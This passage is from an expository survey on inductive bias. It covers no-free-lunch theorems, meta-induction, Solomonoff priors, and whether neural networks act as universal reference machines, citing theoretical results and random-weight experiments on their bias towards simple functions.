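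Wolpert replied in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-Induction* (2023). He accepts that meta-induction can have a real advantage, but says his theorems never excluded this kind of free lunch. The theorems compare the average errors of two methods, while the meta-inductive guarantee concerns how the errors of different methods are related on the same sequence.

For example, there are eight possible sequences of three outcomes, each 0 or 1. If error is the distance between the predicted probability of a 1 and the outcome, then "always 1", "always 0" and "always 1/2" all have an average total error of 1.5 across these sequences. But "always 1" can fall behind "always 0" by 3, and vice versa, while "always 1/2" never falls more than 1.5 behind either. This makes "always 1/2" the safer choice, even though it favors neither outcome.

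Wolpert's point limits what meta-induction can show about the future. Its guarantee covers the whole record and gives no reason to expect that the method with the best record will also do best in the next round. The theorem about learning from past problems leads to the same conclusion, since every continuation remains equally common if all sequences count equally. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Schurz objects that giving all sequences equal probability is itself a strong bias, because it assumes with certainty that the world is irregular. Under this prior, the probability is one that no program could generate the sequence.

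The guarantee also requires that the learner be able to hedge. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if a learner has to answer 0 or 1 outright, every fixed strategy is wrong every time on some sequence. On that sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time.

A more basic limitation is that the meta-inductivist will predict badly if every method in her pool does. She could try to include every computable predictor, but by Putnam's diagonal argument, no computer could then run the mixture. In practice, her choice of which methods to watch is part of her bias.

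### Accessibility from an information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues take up Schurz's idea that a learner only needs to keep pace with methods it could use. They ask how accessible a predictor is, rather than how simple, meaning how short a set of directions would be enough to obtain it. For example, one can specify the text of *Hamlet* by writing it out, sending a compressed file, giving a command that downloads it, or saying "Text of Hamlet" to someone who knows where to find a copy. The length of the directions needed depends on what the recipient already has. The paper calls all the information a learner already has its "information vantage point".

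In the modulo-19 example, it is easy to write a program that settles on $f_1(x)=x$ after the first training example. A program would have to contain information equivalent to all three training examples to pick out $f_2$ before seeing them all.

To make this precise, they give the universal machine $U$ a second input $q$, called an oracle, which holds all the information the learner can access. For a computer connected to the internet, $q$ might include a snapshot of the web. The prior $M^q(x)$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$ when it runs a random program that can read $q$. A program that downloads existing software then counts as short.

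Let $L(M^q,x) = \log_2(1/M^q(x))$ be the total loss of this predictor on the data $x$. If the learner could also read a string $p$, the loss would usually be smaller. The algorithmic mutual information between $p$ and $x$ is the number of bits saved:

$$MI^q(p:x) = L(M^q,x) - L(M^{p\oplus q},x),$$

where $p\oplus q$ means access to both strings. Theorem 3 in their paper compares $M^q$ with any rival predictor $\mu_p$ that has the code $p$:

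$$L(M^q,x) - L(\mu_p,x) \;\le\; MI^q(p:x) - MI^p(q:x) + c \;\le\; MI^q(p:x) + c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ depend only on $U$.

A rival's code may contain information about the data that the learner lacks, and the rival can beat $M^q$ by at most about that amount. Suppose the data are 1,000 coin flips about which $q$ contains no information. $M^q$ loses about 1,000 bits. A rival whose code happens to contain the first 100 flips loses about 900, and its lead of 100 bits equals the information it had in advance. A longer code doesn't help by itself, so adding a million irrelevant random bits to the rival's code would not increase its lead. The term $MI^p(q:x)$ reduces the rival's possible lead if $q$ contains useful information that the rival lacks.

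The final bound holds because a learner that could read both $p$ and $q$ could run the rival's code, so its loss would exceed the rival's by at most a constant. The loss of $M^q$ therefore exceeds the rival's by at most the amount that reading $p$ would reduce it, plus that constant.

A companion theorem covers deliberate attempts to build such a rival. If an $r$-bit program generates the rival's code from $q$ and random bits, the code's expected mutual information with the data is at most $r$ bits plus a constant. A lucky guess can still produce a winning rival, but no short program can do so reliably.

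As in Schurz's argument, the guarantee is that no realistic alternative would predict much better than $M^q$. This does not guarantee that $M^q$ will predict well, and Ebtekar and colleagues say they cannot be sure the world has any structure.

### What happens to the choice of machine

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the choice of $U$ matters little once $q$ is rich enough. If the learner has access to another machine that suits the problem better, $q$ can contain an interpreter for it, and a program only needs a short pointer to that interpreter. They also acknowledge that one can build any finite oracle into a different universal machine $V$, which makes their method ordinary Solomonoff prediction on $V$. The mathematics therefore still contains a choice of machine, and they add the advice to use one that contains what the learner knows.

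This advice excludes many strange machines, but access to more languages does not by itself favour the familiar answer. Suppose $f_1$ and $f_2$ have programs of 10 and 30 bits on machine A, and the reverse on machine B. If $q$ contains interpreters for both machines and one extra bit selects between them, both rules have 11-bit programs and the odds between them are about even. Our own vantage point favours $f_1$ because our textbooks and software contain many more short ways to specify straight lines than to specify $f_2$. This preference reflects our history, so relying on it again raises Hume's question of whether the next problem will resemble that history.

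Ebtekar and colleagues trace the first vantage point to physics and chemistry, where they think functions that simple circuits can compute arise more often than others. If so, evolution never started from a population in which all functions were equally common. This plausibly explains how a bias could arise without anyone choosing it, but it doesn't show that the bias will suit new problems.

The constants still allow odd priors. As with Leike and Hutter's mixtures, a prior that puts 99.9 per cent of its weight on $f_2$ and the rest on $M^q$ still satisfies the theorem, with a constant about 10 bits larger. The extra 10 bits are negligible on a long sequence, but in the modulo-19 example they exceed the information in two labels. Ebtekar and colleagues hope that people can agree on a minimal machine, perhaps one derived from physics, on which all the constants are small. Rathmanner and Hutter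 faced the same difficulty with their "natural" machine, though agreement matters less here because $q$ contains most of the background knowledge.

The learner also has to decide what counts as background and what as data. If a long run of zeros is part of the sequence it is predicting, the probability that $M$ assigns to the next symbol being 1 falls towards zero as the run gets longer. If the zeros are in $q$ and the learner starts a new sequence, the probability of a 1 never falls below some fixed positive number, however many zeros $q$ contains. The theorem applies in both cases, but it compares the learner with competing predictors on different stretches of data.

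Incomputability is a more serious problem for a theory of accessible methods, because no computer can run $M^q$, so it is not accessible itself. The definition of accessibility also ignores computing time, which is limited for real learners. A table of the first billion prime numbers contains almost no information in the sense of Theorem 3, since a short program can print it, but a learner that has the table can easily beat one that has no time to compute it. Ebtekar and colleagues leave a version with time limits to future work. Theorem 3 also applies only to logarithmic loss, so, like Schurz's guarantee, it fails for learners that cannot hedge.

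### Stating a bias without justifying it

The remaining position is that nobody can justify a bias in any absolute sense. Sterkenburg calls it the Bayesian "establishment view" and traces it to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. On this view, a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability and change according to Bayes' rule, but rationality doesn't determine her prior. Sterkenburg credits Colin Howson with the point that inductive assumptions must be restrictive, in that they suit some circumstances and fail in others. The universal prior is then one more assumption, though a very broad one. Sterkenburg mentions that in 2025 de Canson disputed both the view's history and its success.

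Someone who holds this position can accept all the theorems above as conditional statements about what follows from a given model, pool of methods or vantage point. The main difficulty is that the position seems too permissive. If someone puts 99.9 per cent of her prior on $f_2$ and updates correctly, it gives no grounds for calling her irrational.

But it does give ways to question her. A prior has to be in place before the data arrive, and $f_2$ fits the training set only because its added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11. An explicit prior lets us ask what she would have believed if the examples had been at 3, 7 and 12. If she would have favoured a different cubic, built around those inputs, she never had the prior she claims to have. If she would have kept $f_2$, the new examples would probably have contradicted it.

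Another objection is that an unjustified bias doesn't explain why we predict well. Wolpert asked in 1996 how people manage to do so when their prior knowledge is so limited. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that justification relative to a model doesn't answer his question, and an unjustified prior doesn't answer it either. This is a real weakness, though the rival positions don't fully avoid it. Schurz proves, as do Ebtekar and colleagues, that a learner will do nearly as well as its competitors, but this doesn't explain why any of them do well.

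The position also assumes that people can say what their bias is. A statistician with an explicit prior can do this, but an engineer who trains a neural network usually cannot, because the bias depends on how the architecture and the training procedure interact. She would first have to find out which functions her network tends to learn.

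## Whether a neural network can be a reference machine

An engineer who can't write down her network's bias could try to describe it with the theory of universal priors. A universal machine turns a string of bits into an output. Similarly, a network's architecture, meaning the layout of its units and the calculation each one performs, turns a list of weights into a function. If the architecture corresponds to the machine and the weights to the program, then random weights correspond to random program bits. The counterpart of the universal prior is the network prior,

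$$P_A(f) = \Pr_\theta\,[A(\theta) = f],$$

which is the probability that architecture $A$ computes the function $f$ when its weights $\theta$ are random. Engineers usually start training from random weights, so most networks come with such a prior.

For a very small network, one can work out the prior by hand. Take a single unit with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ are each −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, there are 27 equally likely settings.

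| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Eleven others, such as "both inputs are 1" | 1 each |
| "Exactly one input is 1", "the inputs are equal", "not both inputs are 1" | 0 |

Suppose the training set gives the input (1,1) the label 1. Ten settings fit this, and six of them also output 1 for the input (0,0). The probability of a 1 at (0,0) therefore rises from 9/27 to 6/10, whereas under an even prior over all 16 functions it would stay at 1/2. So learners no longer tie under the network prior. But this prior depends on how the unit treats a sum of zero. If the unit outputs 1 when the sum is zero or above, "always 1" gets 12 settings and "always 0" gets 4.

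### Four conditions

The architecture of this unit resembles a reference machine in that it determines which functions the learner favours. Solomonoff's guarantees require much more. For a network to inherit them, four things would have to be true:

- With suitable weights, it can express every computable function.
- Its prior dominates every other computable prior, so it never loses more than a fixed number of bits to a rival.
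- Translation between the network and ordinary machines is cheap, because the translation cost determines that number of bits.
- Training has roughly the same effect as conditioning the prior on the data.

A neural network of fixed size cannot express every computable function. With 1,000 weights of 8 bits each, it has $2^{8000}$ possible settings, so it can compute at most that many functions. There are $2^{8192}$ ways to label the 8,192 strings of 13 bits with 0 or 1, so the network can produce only a tiny fraction of them. Most networks also perform a fixed number of steps on each input. Transformers are the architecture behind today's large language models. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that no real transformer is strictly universal, because it has a finite number of layers and a finite context window (the amount of text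 it can process at once).

In theory, a network can avoid this limit by applying the same layers repeatedly with a memory that can grow. A language model can also avoid it by writing intermediate text before it answers. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) cites proofs that both methods allow a transformer to imitate any Turing machine. Real systems still stop at some maximum length.

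Dominance fails for a more basic reason. A computer could in principle go through all the weight settings of a fixed-size network and add up the probabilities, so its prior's predictions are computable. Putnam's diagonal argument therefore gives a computable sequence on which the network falls further and further behind a computable rival. The program that generates this sequence needs to contain only the architecture and the rule for drawing initial weights, which usually take a few pages of code.

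Neither a larger network nor a computable mixture of networks of every size gives a universal prior. Such a prior would have to include networks that may run forever without giving an answer, so no computer could calculate its predictions exactly.

The number of bits needed to translate between ordinary programs and neural networks depends on the direction. A short ordinary program can simulate a network. But for the network to serve as a reference machine, random weights must also have a reasonable chance of forming an interpreter for ordinary programs. If an interpreter needs exact values for 500 weights of 8 bits each, that chance is $2^{-4000}$ and the translation constant is 4,000 bits. The other weights add nothing to the constant if they can take any value, but in a densely connected network many of them would interfere and have to be switched off, which would increase it. By comparison,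 the three training labels in the modulo-19 example contain less than 13 bits of information.

Conditioning on the data would mean drawing random weights over and over and keeping only the settings that reproduce the training labels. Training instead starts from one random setting and repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This could favour functions that are easy to reach over functions that many settings compute.

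### Small weights and short programs

Several proofs nevertheless connect networks with program length. Musat's is about weight decay, a common technique that penalises large weights during training. The network in the proof is a looped transformer, which applies one block of layers again and again and adds a blank position to its memory after each pass. Every weight is a whole multiple of a fixed step $\delta$, up to a fixed maximum. For a computable function $f$, let $S(f)$ be the smallest possible value of $\sum_i |\theta_i/\delta|^p$ among all networks of this kind that compute $f$, where the $\theta_i$ are the weights. With $p=2$, this is the sum of squares that weight decay usually penalises, measured in steps of $\delta$. If every non-zero weight is $\delta$ or $-\delta$, the sum simply counts them. Musat proves that as the complexity of $f$ grows,

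$$S(f)\cdot\frac{\log_2 K(f)}{K(f)} \to 1.$$

So when the shortest program for $f$ is very long, $S(f)$ is close to the program's length divided by the logarithm of that length.

The proof shows how to convert a network into a program and a program into a network. The program for a network lists the network's non-zero weights. If there are $N$ of them, recording each one's position takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so the program is about $N \log_2 N$ bits long. To convert a program into a network, Musat stores the program's bits in the positions of the non-zero entries in a large, mostly zero grid of weights. The rest of the network reads these positions and runs the program.

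The convergence is slow. For a program of a million bits, the length divided by its logarithm is about 50,000. Musat's construction uses about 375,000 non-zero weights just to store such a program, and for a trillion bits it still uses more than twice the number the formula gives. A better construction might converge faster, but the theorem provides little information about functions of modest complexity.

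Musat also shows that if the penalty on the weights during training has the right strength for the task, the best possible network compresses the data nearly as well as the most probable function under a prior proportional to $2^{-K(f)}$. This holds in the limit of infinitely complex tasks and only for the global optimum. No training procedure can find that optimum in every case, because doing so would provide information about Kolmogorov complexity that no computer can calculate. Practical networks do have finite precision, but most don't loop, and their size is fixed before training.

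Another result in the same paper counts against the analogy between random weights and random program bits. Musat considers ever larger looped transformers with independent random weights. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm tends to zero. If it stays finite, almost all of the networks never output anything. So a function with a short program has a network with a small norm, but random weights may hardly ever produce that network. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still give a reasonable prior over programs, and notes that earlier work on networks without loops had more positive findings.

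Those networks are closer to the ones in common use. According to Musat, a 2025 theorem by Jacot applies to one type, the ResNet, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. For any real-valued function, Jacot gives upper and lower bounds that relate the smallest weight norm of a ResNet that approximates the function to the size of the smallest binary circuit that does so. The theorem doesn't require loops, but a circuit needs more gates to repeat a step, so a short program that runs for a long time may need a very large circuit. Circuit size is therefore a different measure of simplicity from program length. Like Musat's theorem, Jacot's is about the smallest suitable network, which training may not find.

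### Description lengths for transformers

Shaw and colleagues start from the idea that the best model is the one that allows the shortest description of the data. The description has two parts, which give the weights and then the labels with the help of the model:

$$\text{total bits} = -\log_2 \alpha(\theta) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X, \theta).$$

Here $\alpha(\theta)$ is a prior over weights, and $p(Y \mid X, \theta)$ is the probability the network assigns to the labels $Y$ given the inputs $X$. Standard training minimises only the second term. Shaw and colleagues ask whether some choice of $\alpha$ would make the total as short as the best description that uses ordinary programs.

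They prove that one exists for a family of transformers whose number of layers grows with the running time allowed to programs and whose context window grows with the memory allowed. Within these limits, the shortest total exceeds the shortest total for programs by at most a constant. The proof uses a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights. Most of the weights form an interpreter, and the program is stored in a series of adjustable inputs placed before the data.

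In the simplest version of the proof, the prior gives the weights for a program $z$ a probability of $2^{-\text{length}(z)}$ and gives every other setting of the weights zero. The preference for short programs therefore comes from this prior, not from the transformer, and random initial weights would not produce it. The bound on the description's length also depends on where the network stores the program. If it uses the ordinary weights inside the layers, the bound grows with the square of the program's length, so a 1,000-bit program could take around a million bits. Musat avoids this by leaving most of the weights at zero.

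Shaw and colleagues also construct a version that standard training methods can optimise, and test it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. They compare ordinary training with training on the new objective, and also build a solution with the compiler.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
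|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Standard | Not applicable | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by compiler | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

A solution with a penalty about 3,000 times smaller exists, and it scores much better on the new objective, but training from random weights doesn't reach it. So choosing a good prior isn't enough if training can't search it well. Shaw and colleagues had similar trouble with a much smaller network that only had to copy its input.

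### Continuous weights inside the universal prior

The programs in Solomonoff's sum are separate strings of bits, whereas theorists usually treat a network's weights as continuous. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect the two. Their starting point is the Bayesian evidence $Z_n$, the probability that a model gives to $n$ observations $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ when one averages over its prior $\varphi(w)$ on weights:

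$$Z_n = \int \varphi(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid w)\, dw.$$

They construct one Turing machine that imitates this average for every $n$. The machine picks a region of weight space at random and generates an observation from the weights at its centre. Before later observations it moves to smaller and smaller parts of that region. At step $t$, the error from using the centre is at most $1/t^2$ in the logarithm of the probability. These errors add up to at most $\pi^2/6$, however many observations there are. If the machine has a code of $l$ bits, it follows that

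$$-\log_2 M(z) \le -\log_2 Z_n + l + 2.4,$$

where $M(z)$ is the universal prior's probability for the observations.

For independent data and under further technical conditions, the evidence depends on the learning coefficient, $\lambda$, a geometric measure of simplicity. It adds about $\lambda \log_2 n$ bits to the total loss, and so to the code length, where $n$ is the number of observations. In simple statistical models, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. In networks, many different weight settings can compute the same function, and $\lambda$ can be much smaller. With 1,000 parameters and a million observations, a $\lambda$ of 500 adds about 10,000 bits and a $\lambda$ of 50 adds about 1,000.

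Troiani and Murfet assume that the weights stay within a bounded region, that probabilities change smoothly with the weights, and that no outcome has a probability below some positive minimum. Practical networks could plausibly meet these conditions, and the proof doesn't require the network to have loops or unlimited size. But the theorem shows that the universal prior does nearly as well as the network. Treating the network as a reference machine would require showing that the network does nearly as well as the universal prior. The theorem also holds for any computable model that meets the assumptions, including a suitable model of a biased coin. It describes an average over all settings of the weights, whereas training normally produces one.

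### Why the label explains little

Sterkenburg points out that every computable prediction method approximates Solomonoff's predictor for some universal machine, so describing a network as such an approximation tells us little about it. For example, one method always gives a 1 a probability of 0.9. A machine can be designed to match it by looking at the first bit of its program. If that bit is 1, the machine prints random bits that are 1 nine times out of ten. If it is 0, the machine waits a billion steps and then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. The machine is universal because it can still run every program eventually, but stopping the calculation before the billionth step gives exactly the method that always predicts 0.9. The same construction works if a trained network, even a badly trained one, replaces that method.

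The theory also has no criterion for a good approximation, and two approximations may not converge on the same predictions even when a computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg thinks advice to approximate the universal prior is little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He discusses sampling experiments in which random networks tend to compute functions that a standard compression program can describe briefly. He thinks this may be significant, but doubts that it helps to call this preference for compressible functions a stand-in for "the" universal prior. He thinks researchers should instead ask what kinds of data the preference suits.

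This objection applies only to the label. It doesn't rule out a more specific claim that fixes a machine in advance and bounds how many bits the network can lose to programs on that machine, because Sterkenburg chooses the machine to suit a method already given.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that the training objective of a language model doesn't supply a preference for short programs. Language models learn to give high probability to the next piece of text. If the training text follows a distribution $P$ and the model gives the distribution $Q$, the average loss is

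$$H(P) + D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q).$$

The first term, the entropy of $P$, doesn't depend on the model. The second term measures how far $Q$ is from $P$ and is zero only when they are equal. The best possible model therefore matches $P$, the distribution it receives, and the formula doesn't involve programs.

If an engineer filters or reweights the text, the model copies the altered distribution. Suppose 1 per cent of the documents are about mathematics and she includes each of these ten times. They now make up about 9 per cent of the training set, and the loss is lowest when the model reproduces that share. The architecture limits which distributions the model can represent, and more computing power only brings the model closer to the best of these. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the inductive bias comes from the choice of data and architecture. They cite Grau-Moya and colleagues, who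 trained networks on the output of programs for a universal machine. The networks' preference for program-like patterns came from the process that generated the data.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes unlimited training data. With a finite training set, many distributions fit about equally well, and the model's predictions for new text depend on which one training selects. Someone who believes that networks have a universal bias can accept that the loss doesn't provide it, because they think it comes from the architecture, the initial weights and the path of training. Zenil and colleagues themselves say that a network could learn to approximate Solomonoff's method. They also make a point similar to Sterkenburg's, that using a network as a black box still involves choosing a reference machine but makes the choice harder to see.

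### Do networks search for programs?

A more ambitious hypothesis is that deep learning works because it is a practical form of program synthesis, the automatic search for programs that meet a specification. On this view, training finds compact algorithms that explain the data, though it does so very differently from trying programs one by one.

The best evidence comes from studies of how trained networks work internally. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the possible pairs. It first memorised these pairs and did badly on the rest, but much later in training its accuracy on the rest rose sharply until it got nearly all of them right. By then it represented numbers as positions on a circle and added them by combining rotations. The memorised answers had already fitted the training pairs, so the data alone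 can't explain the change. Weight decay can cause this kind of delayed improvement, which fits Musat's link between small weights and short programs.

Such cases show that networks can learn algorithms, but not that they usually do, or that they favour algorithms according to program length. Engineers also find that generalisation depends on the choice of architecture and on data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, such as mirror images with the same labels. If ordinary architectures came with a universal bias, neither should matter much once there is plenty of data.

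Defenders can reply that universal priors agree only up to an additive constant, which matters more when the dataset is small. Two architectures are then like two reference machines, and augmentation gives the learner information that it would otherwise need data to learn. This reply is reasonable for small datasets, but it limits how much augmentation can help. Suppose 200 bits are enough to state that mirror images have the same label. If the constant is small, a learner with a universal prior should lose only about 200 bits in total by not being told this, or 0.0002 bits per label over a million labels. If augmentation saves far more, either the constant is very large or training is a poor substitute for conditioning.

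The reply also leaves unexplained why the world's regularities would have short descriptions on the network. Without such descriptions, even a network that met all four conditions would not predict well from a modest amount of data.

### How to make the claim testable

No finite experiment can refute the claim that a network loses at most "a constant" to every program, because the constant could always be larger. Nor can the claim be literally true of a computable network, by Putnam's argument. A testable version needs limits on program length and running time and a constant $c$ fixed beforehand. For every predictor $q$ within the limits and every sequence $x$, it would say that

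$$L_{\text{net}}(x) \le L_q(x) + \text{length}(q) + c,$$

where $L$ is the total loss in bits when each symbol is predicted before it is revealed. If $q$ has 20 bits and $c$ is 100, the network can fall behind by at most 120 bits, however long the sequence is. A gap that keeps growing past that limit would refute the claim.

Zenil and colleagues report a test of this kind on 26 versions of language models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters. The models predicted streams of digits produced by a specified class of programs. The test compared them with the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, a simple method that predicts from how often each symbol has appeared. A mixture that gives this code a weight of 0.1 can lose at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits to it. After 24 symbols, the best model had lost 4.5 bits to the code, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128.

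The weight of 0.1 is a choice, so these figures only rule out a mixture that gives the simple code a fairly large weight. Longer streams are more informative. Over 256 symbols, the three models closest to the limit settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as expected from mixtures that give the code a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,192. Other models kept falling further behind, which is evidence against dominance, at least over that range. However, the models had learned mainly from ordinary text and gave some probability to continuations that none of the programs could produce, so some of the loss may reflect uncertainty about the task.

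A test should also separate program length from simpler kinds of regularity. A compressor that looks for repeated strings will favour repetitive data, and so will a network, but their agreement is little evidence about program length. Zenil and colleagues recommend comparing sequences that are equally compressible by ordinary methods but differ in the length of the programs that generate them. In their experiments, a statistical compressor predicted the next bit better than a transformer did, but was no better at identifying the process that generated the data.

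Finally, a researcher has to test the prior and the training separately, since training could fail to follow a suitable prior, as may have happened with parity. On small problems, she can draw random weights many times, keep the draws that fit the training data, and compare how often each function appears among them with how often training produces it.

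## Experiments on networks with random weights

To find out which functions a network is most likely to compute before training, a researcher can draw all its weights at random, run it on every possible input and record the labels. These labels define the function that the network computes with those weights. She repeats this millions of times with new weights. The share of draws that produce a given function estimates its probability under the network prior, which she can compare with an estimate of the function's complexity.

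Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, sampled random weights for a small network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and the network can compute nearly all of them. If all were equally probable, 10 billion draws would almost certainly never give the same function twice. In the experiment, some functions came up repeatedly, and all the common ones had short descriptions.

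The $r$-th most common function had a probability of about $1/(89r)$, so the most common one made up roughly 1 per cent of the draws. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate from this formula that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, since 10 billion draws are too few to measure probabilities far below one in 10 billion.

### The bound behind the experiment

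The idea came from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. They adapted a result about universal machines to ordinary processes that turn inputs into outputs. If a process receives random inputs, the probability of an output $x$ satisfies approximately

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x) - b},$$

where $\tilde K(x)$ is a computable estimate of the complexity of $x$, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the process but not on $x$.

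If a simple process produces an output often, that output can't be very complex. Anyone who knows the process can run it on every input and work out the probability of each output. These probabilities define a code, so an output with a probability of 1/1000 can be described in about 10 bits plus a description of the process. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists RNA and protein shapes, financial models and differential equations among the systems that show this pattern.

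The counts are better evidence than the theoretical argument, which has two weaknesses when the process is a network. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019), the description of the process must be much shorter than that of a typical output. The functions here are only 128 bits long, and a program that describes the network is probably longer. Valle Pérez and colleagues also point out that the bound doesn't prove that a process is biased, because a process that makes all outputs equally probable satisfies it too. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) adds that nobody fully understands which systems will show the bias.

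The bound also limits probability only from above. On a universal machine, every output with a short program has a high probability, but an ordinary process can make a simple output very rare. In their *Supplementary Information*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues give an example with five inputs, where the label is 1 if the last two inputs are equal. The function's labels are 1001 repeated eight times, yet it never appeared in 100 million draws. *Generic predictions of output probability* finds that outputs with probabilities far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. There are few such inputs, so these outputs have little probability in total. But a reference machine needs a lower bound on the probability of each simple function, and the experiments give no evidence of one.

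### Measuring complexity by compression

Both experiments replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a standard way of shortening files. The researcher lists the 128 inputs in binary order and writes their labels as one string. The method cuts this string from left to right into pieces, each just long enough not to have occurred before. The more pieces there are, the higher the complexity.

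If the label copies the last input, the string is 0101…01. The method cuts it into three pieces, "0", "1" and the rest, because the rest repeats what came before. A string of coin flips needs many more pieces.

This measure detects repetition but misses some other regularities. It would rate a million binary digits of π as nearly incompressible, although a short program can print them. The result also depends on the order of the inputs. A function that copies the first input gives three pieces and one that copies the fourth gives four. Yet a network with independent random weights treats all its inputs alike, so it computes both functions equally often. A scrambled order would make both look complex. Mingard and colleagues reply that anyone using such an order would have to describe it as well.

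Valle Pérez and colleagues found similar correlations with other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for a function, so the pattern isn't peculiar to Lempel–Ziv. But the functions are only 128 bits long, and at that length the choice of language can still matter despite the invariance theorem. The experiments therefore show a bias towards functions that are simple in a few familiar languages.

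### Changing the scale of the weights

A network that favours simple functions may generalise well because of something else about it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the bias while keeping the architecture fixed.

Valle Pérez and colleagues had used ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Changing the size of the random weights hardly affects the bias of such networks. Mingard and colleagues instead used the tanh function, which squeezes any sum to between −1 and 1. Their network had seven inputs and ten hidden layers of 40 units. They drew its weights from a bell curve and varied the curve's width, $\sigma_w$, from 1 to 8, with 100 million draws.

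With $\sigma_w = 1$, the network behaved much like one with ReLUs. The probability of a function $f$ fell roughly as

$$P(f) \sim 2^{-\tilde K(f)}.$$

The bias towards simple functions was weaker in networks with larger weights. Mingard and colleagues also describe a theoretical limit in which the network is infinitely wide and both its depth and $\sigma_w$ grow without bound. Every label is then an independent coin flip, which gives the even prior of the no free lunch theorems.

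A moderate weakening of the bias matters because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. If the probability instead falls as $2^{-0.9K}$, the functions with a complexity of 120 bits have $2^{10}$, or about a thousand, times the total probability of those with 20 bits.

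At $\sigma_w = 8$, nearly all draws of the weights give complex functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but the average function's probability is only $3 \times 10^{-39}$, so each of these simple functions would appear about once in 34 trillion draws.

### From the prior to trained networks

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. They trained 1,000 networks from different random weights for each target function. On simple targets, networks that started with $\sigma_w = 1$ made far fewer test errors than those that started with $\sigma_w = 8$. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex ones. A learner that picked at random from the functions that fit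 the training data did no better than chance on any target.

The two kinds of network also produced different functions. In a test with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, the functions had a complexity of at most about 70 for networks with small weights and at least about 70 for networks with large weights.

Large initial weights also change where training starts and how it proceeds, so this comparison leaves an alternative explanation. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted the results of training from the prior alone. If a function gives the wrong label for a fraction $\epsilon$ of all inputs, its chance of fitting $m$ independent examples is $(1-\epsilon)^m$. With 20 examples, this chance is 12 per cent for a function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs and about one in a million for one that is wrong on half. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the total prior probability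 by the average chance of fitting over the five most accurate functions.

The predictions followed the main trends in the complexity of the functions that trained networks found. They were similar when the average included one function or fifty instead of five. Since the calculation uses no information about the training procedure, the agreement is good evidence that the prior accounts for most of the difference between the two kinds of network. But it comes from one small problem, and Mingard and colleagues accept that training can add useful biases of its own.

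The no free lunch theorems require that the networks' advantage on simple targets be balanced by worse performance on others. In tests with five inputs, the networks could do worse than chance on parity. On most complex functions the disadvantage can be tiny, because about half of all functions have nearly the maximum complexity, and small losses across them add up to balance a large advantage on the few simple ones.

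The *Peer Review File* for the paper records a dispute about how much such a small problem can show. One referee called the network "extremely unrealistic" and opposed publication. Mingard and colleagues replied that the network can compute all $2^{128}$ functions and could easily overfit, so it poses the puzzle they want to explain. They also found similar results in calculations for infinitely wide networks. Two other referees recommended the paper.

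The reply justifies the choice of network better than the choice of data, because functions of seven bits have nothing like the shapes and textures in photographs. Mingard and colleagues therefore also trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs. Errors on new images rose with the scale of the initial weights and with depth. On the digits, the difference in error between small and large initial weights shrank when they replaced some labels with wrong ones. These trends match the seven-bit experiment, but the image problems were too large for them to make the same prediction from the prior.

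### Wide networks that copy narrow ones

The counts show a bias but not its source. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that one source is redundancy, because many weight settings of a wide network compute the same function as a narrow one.

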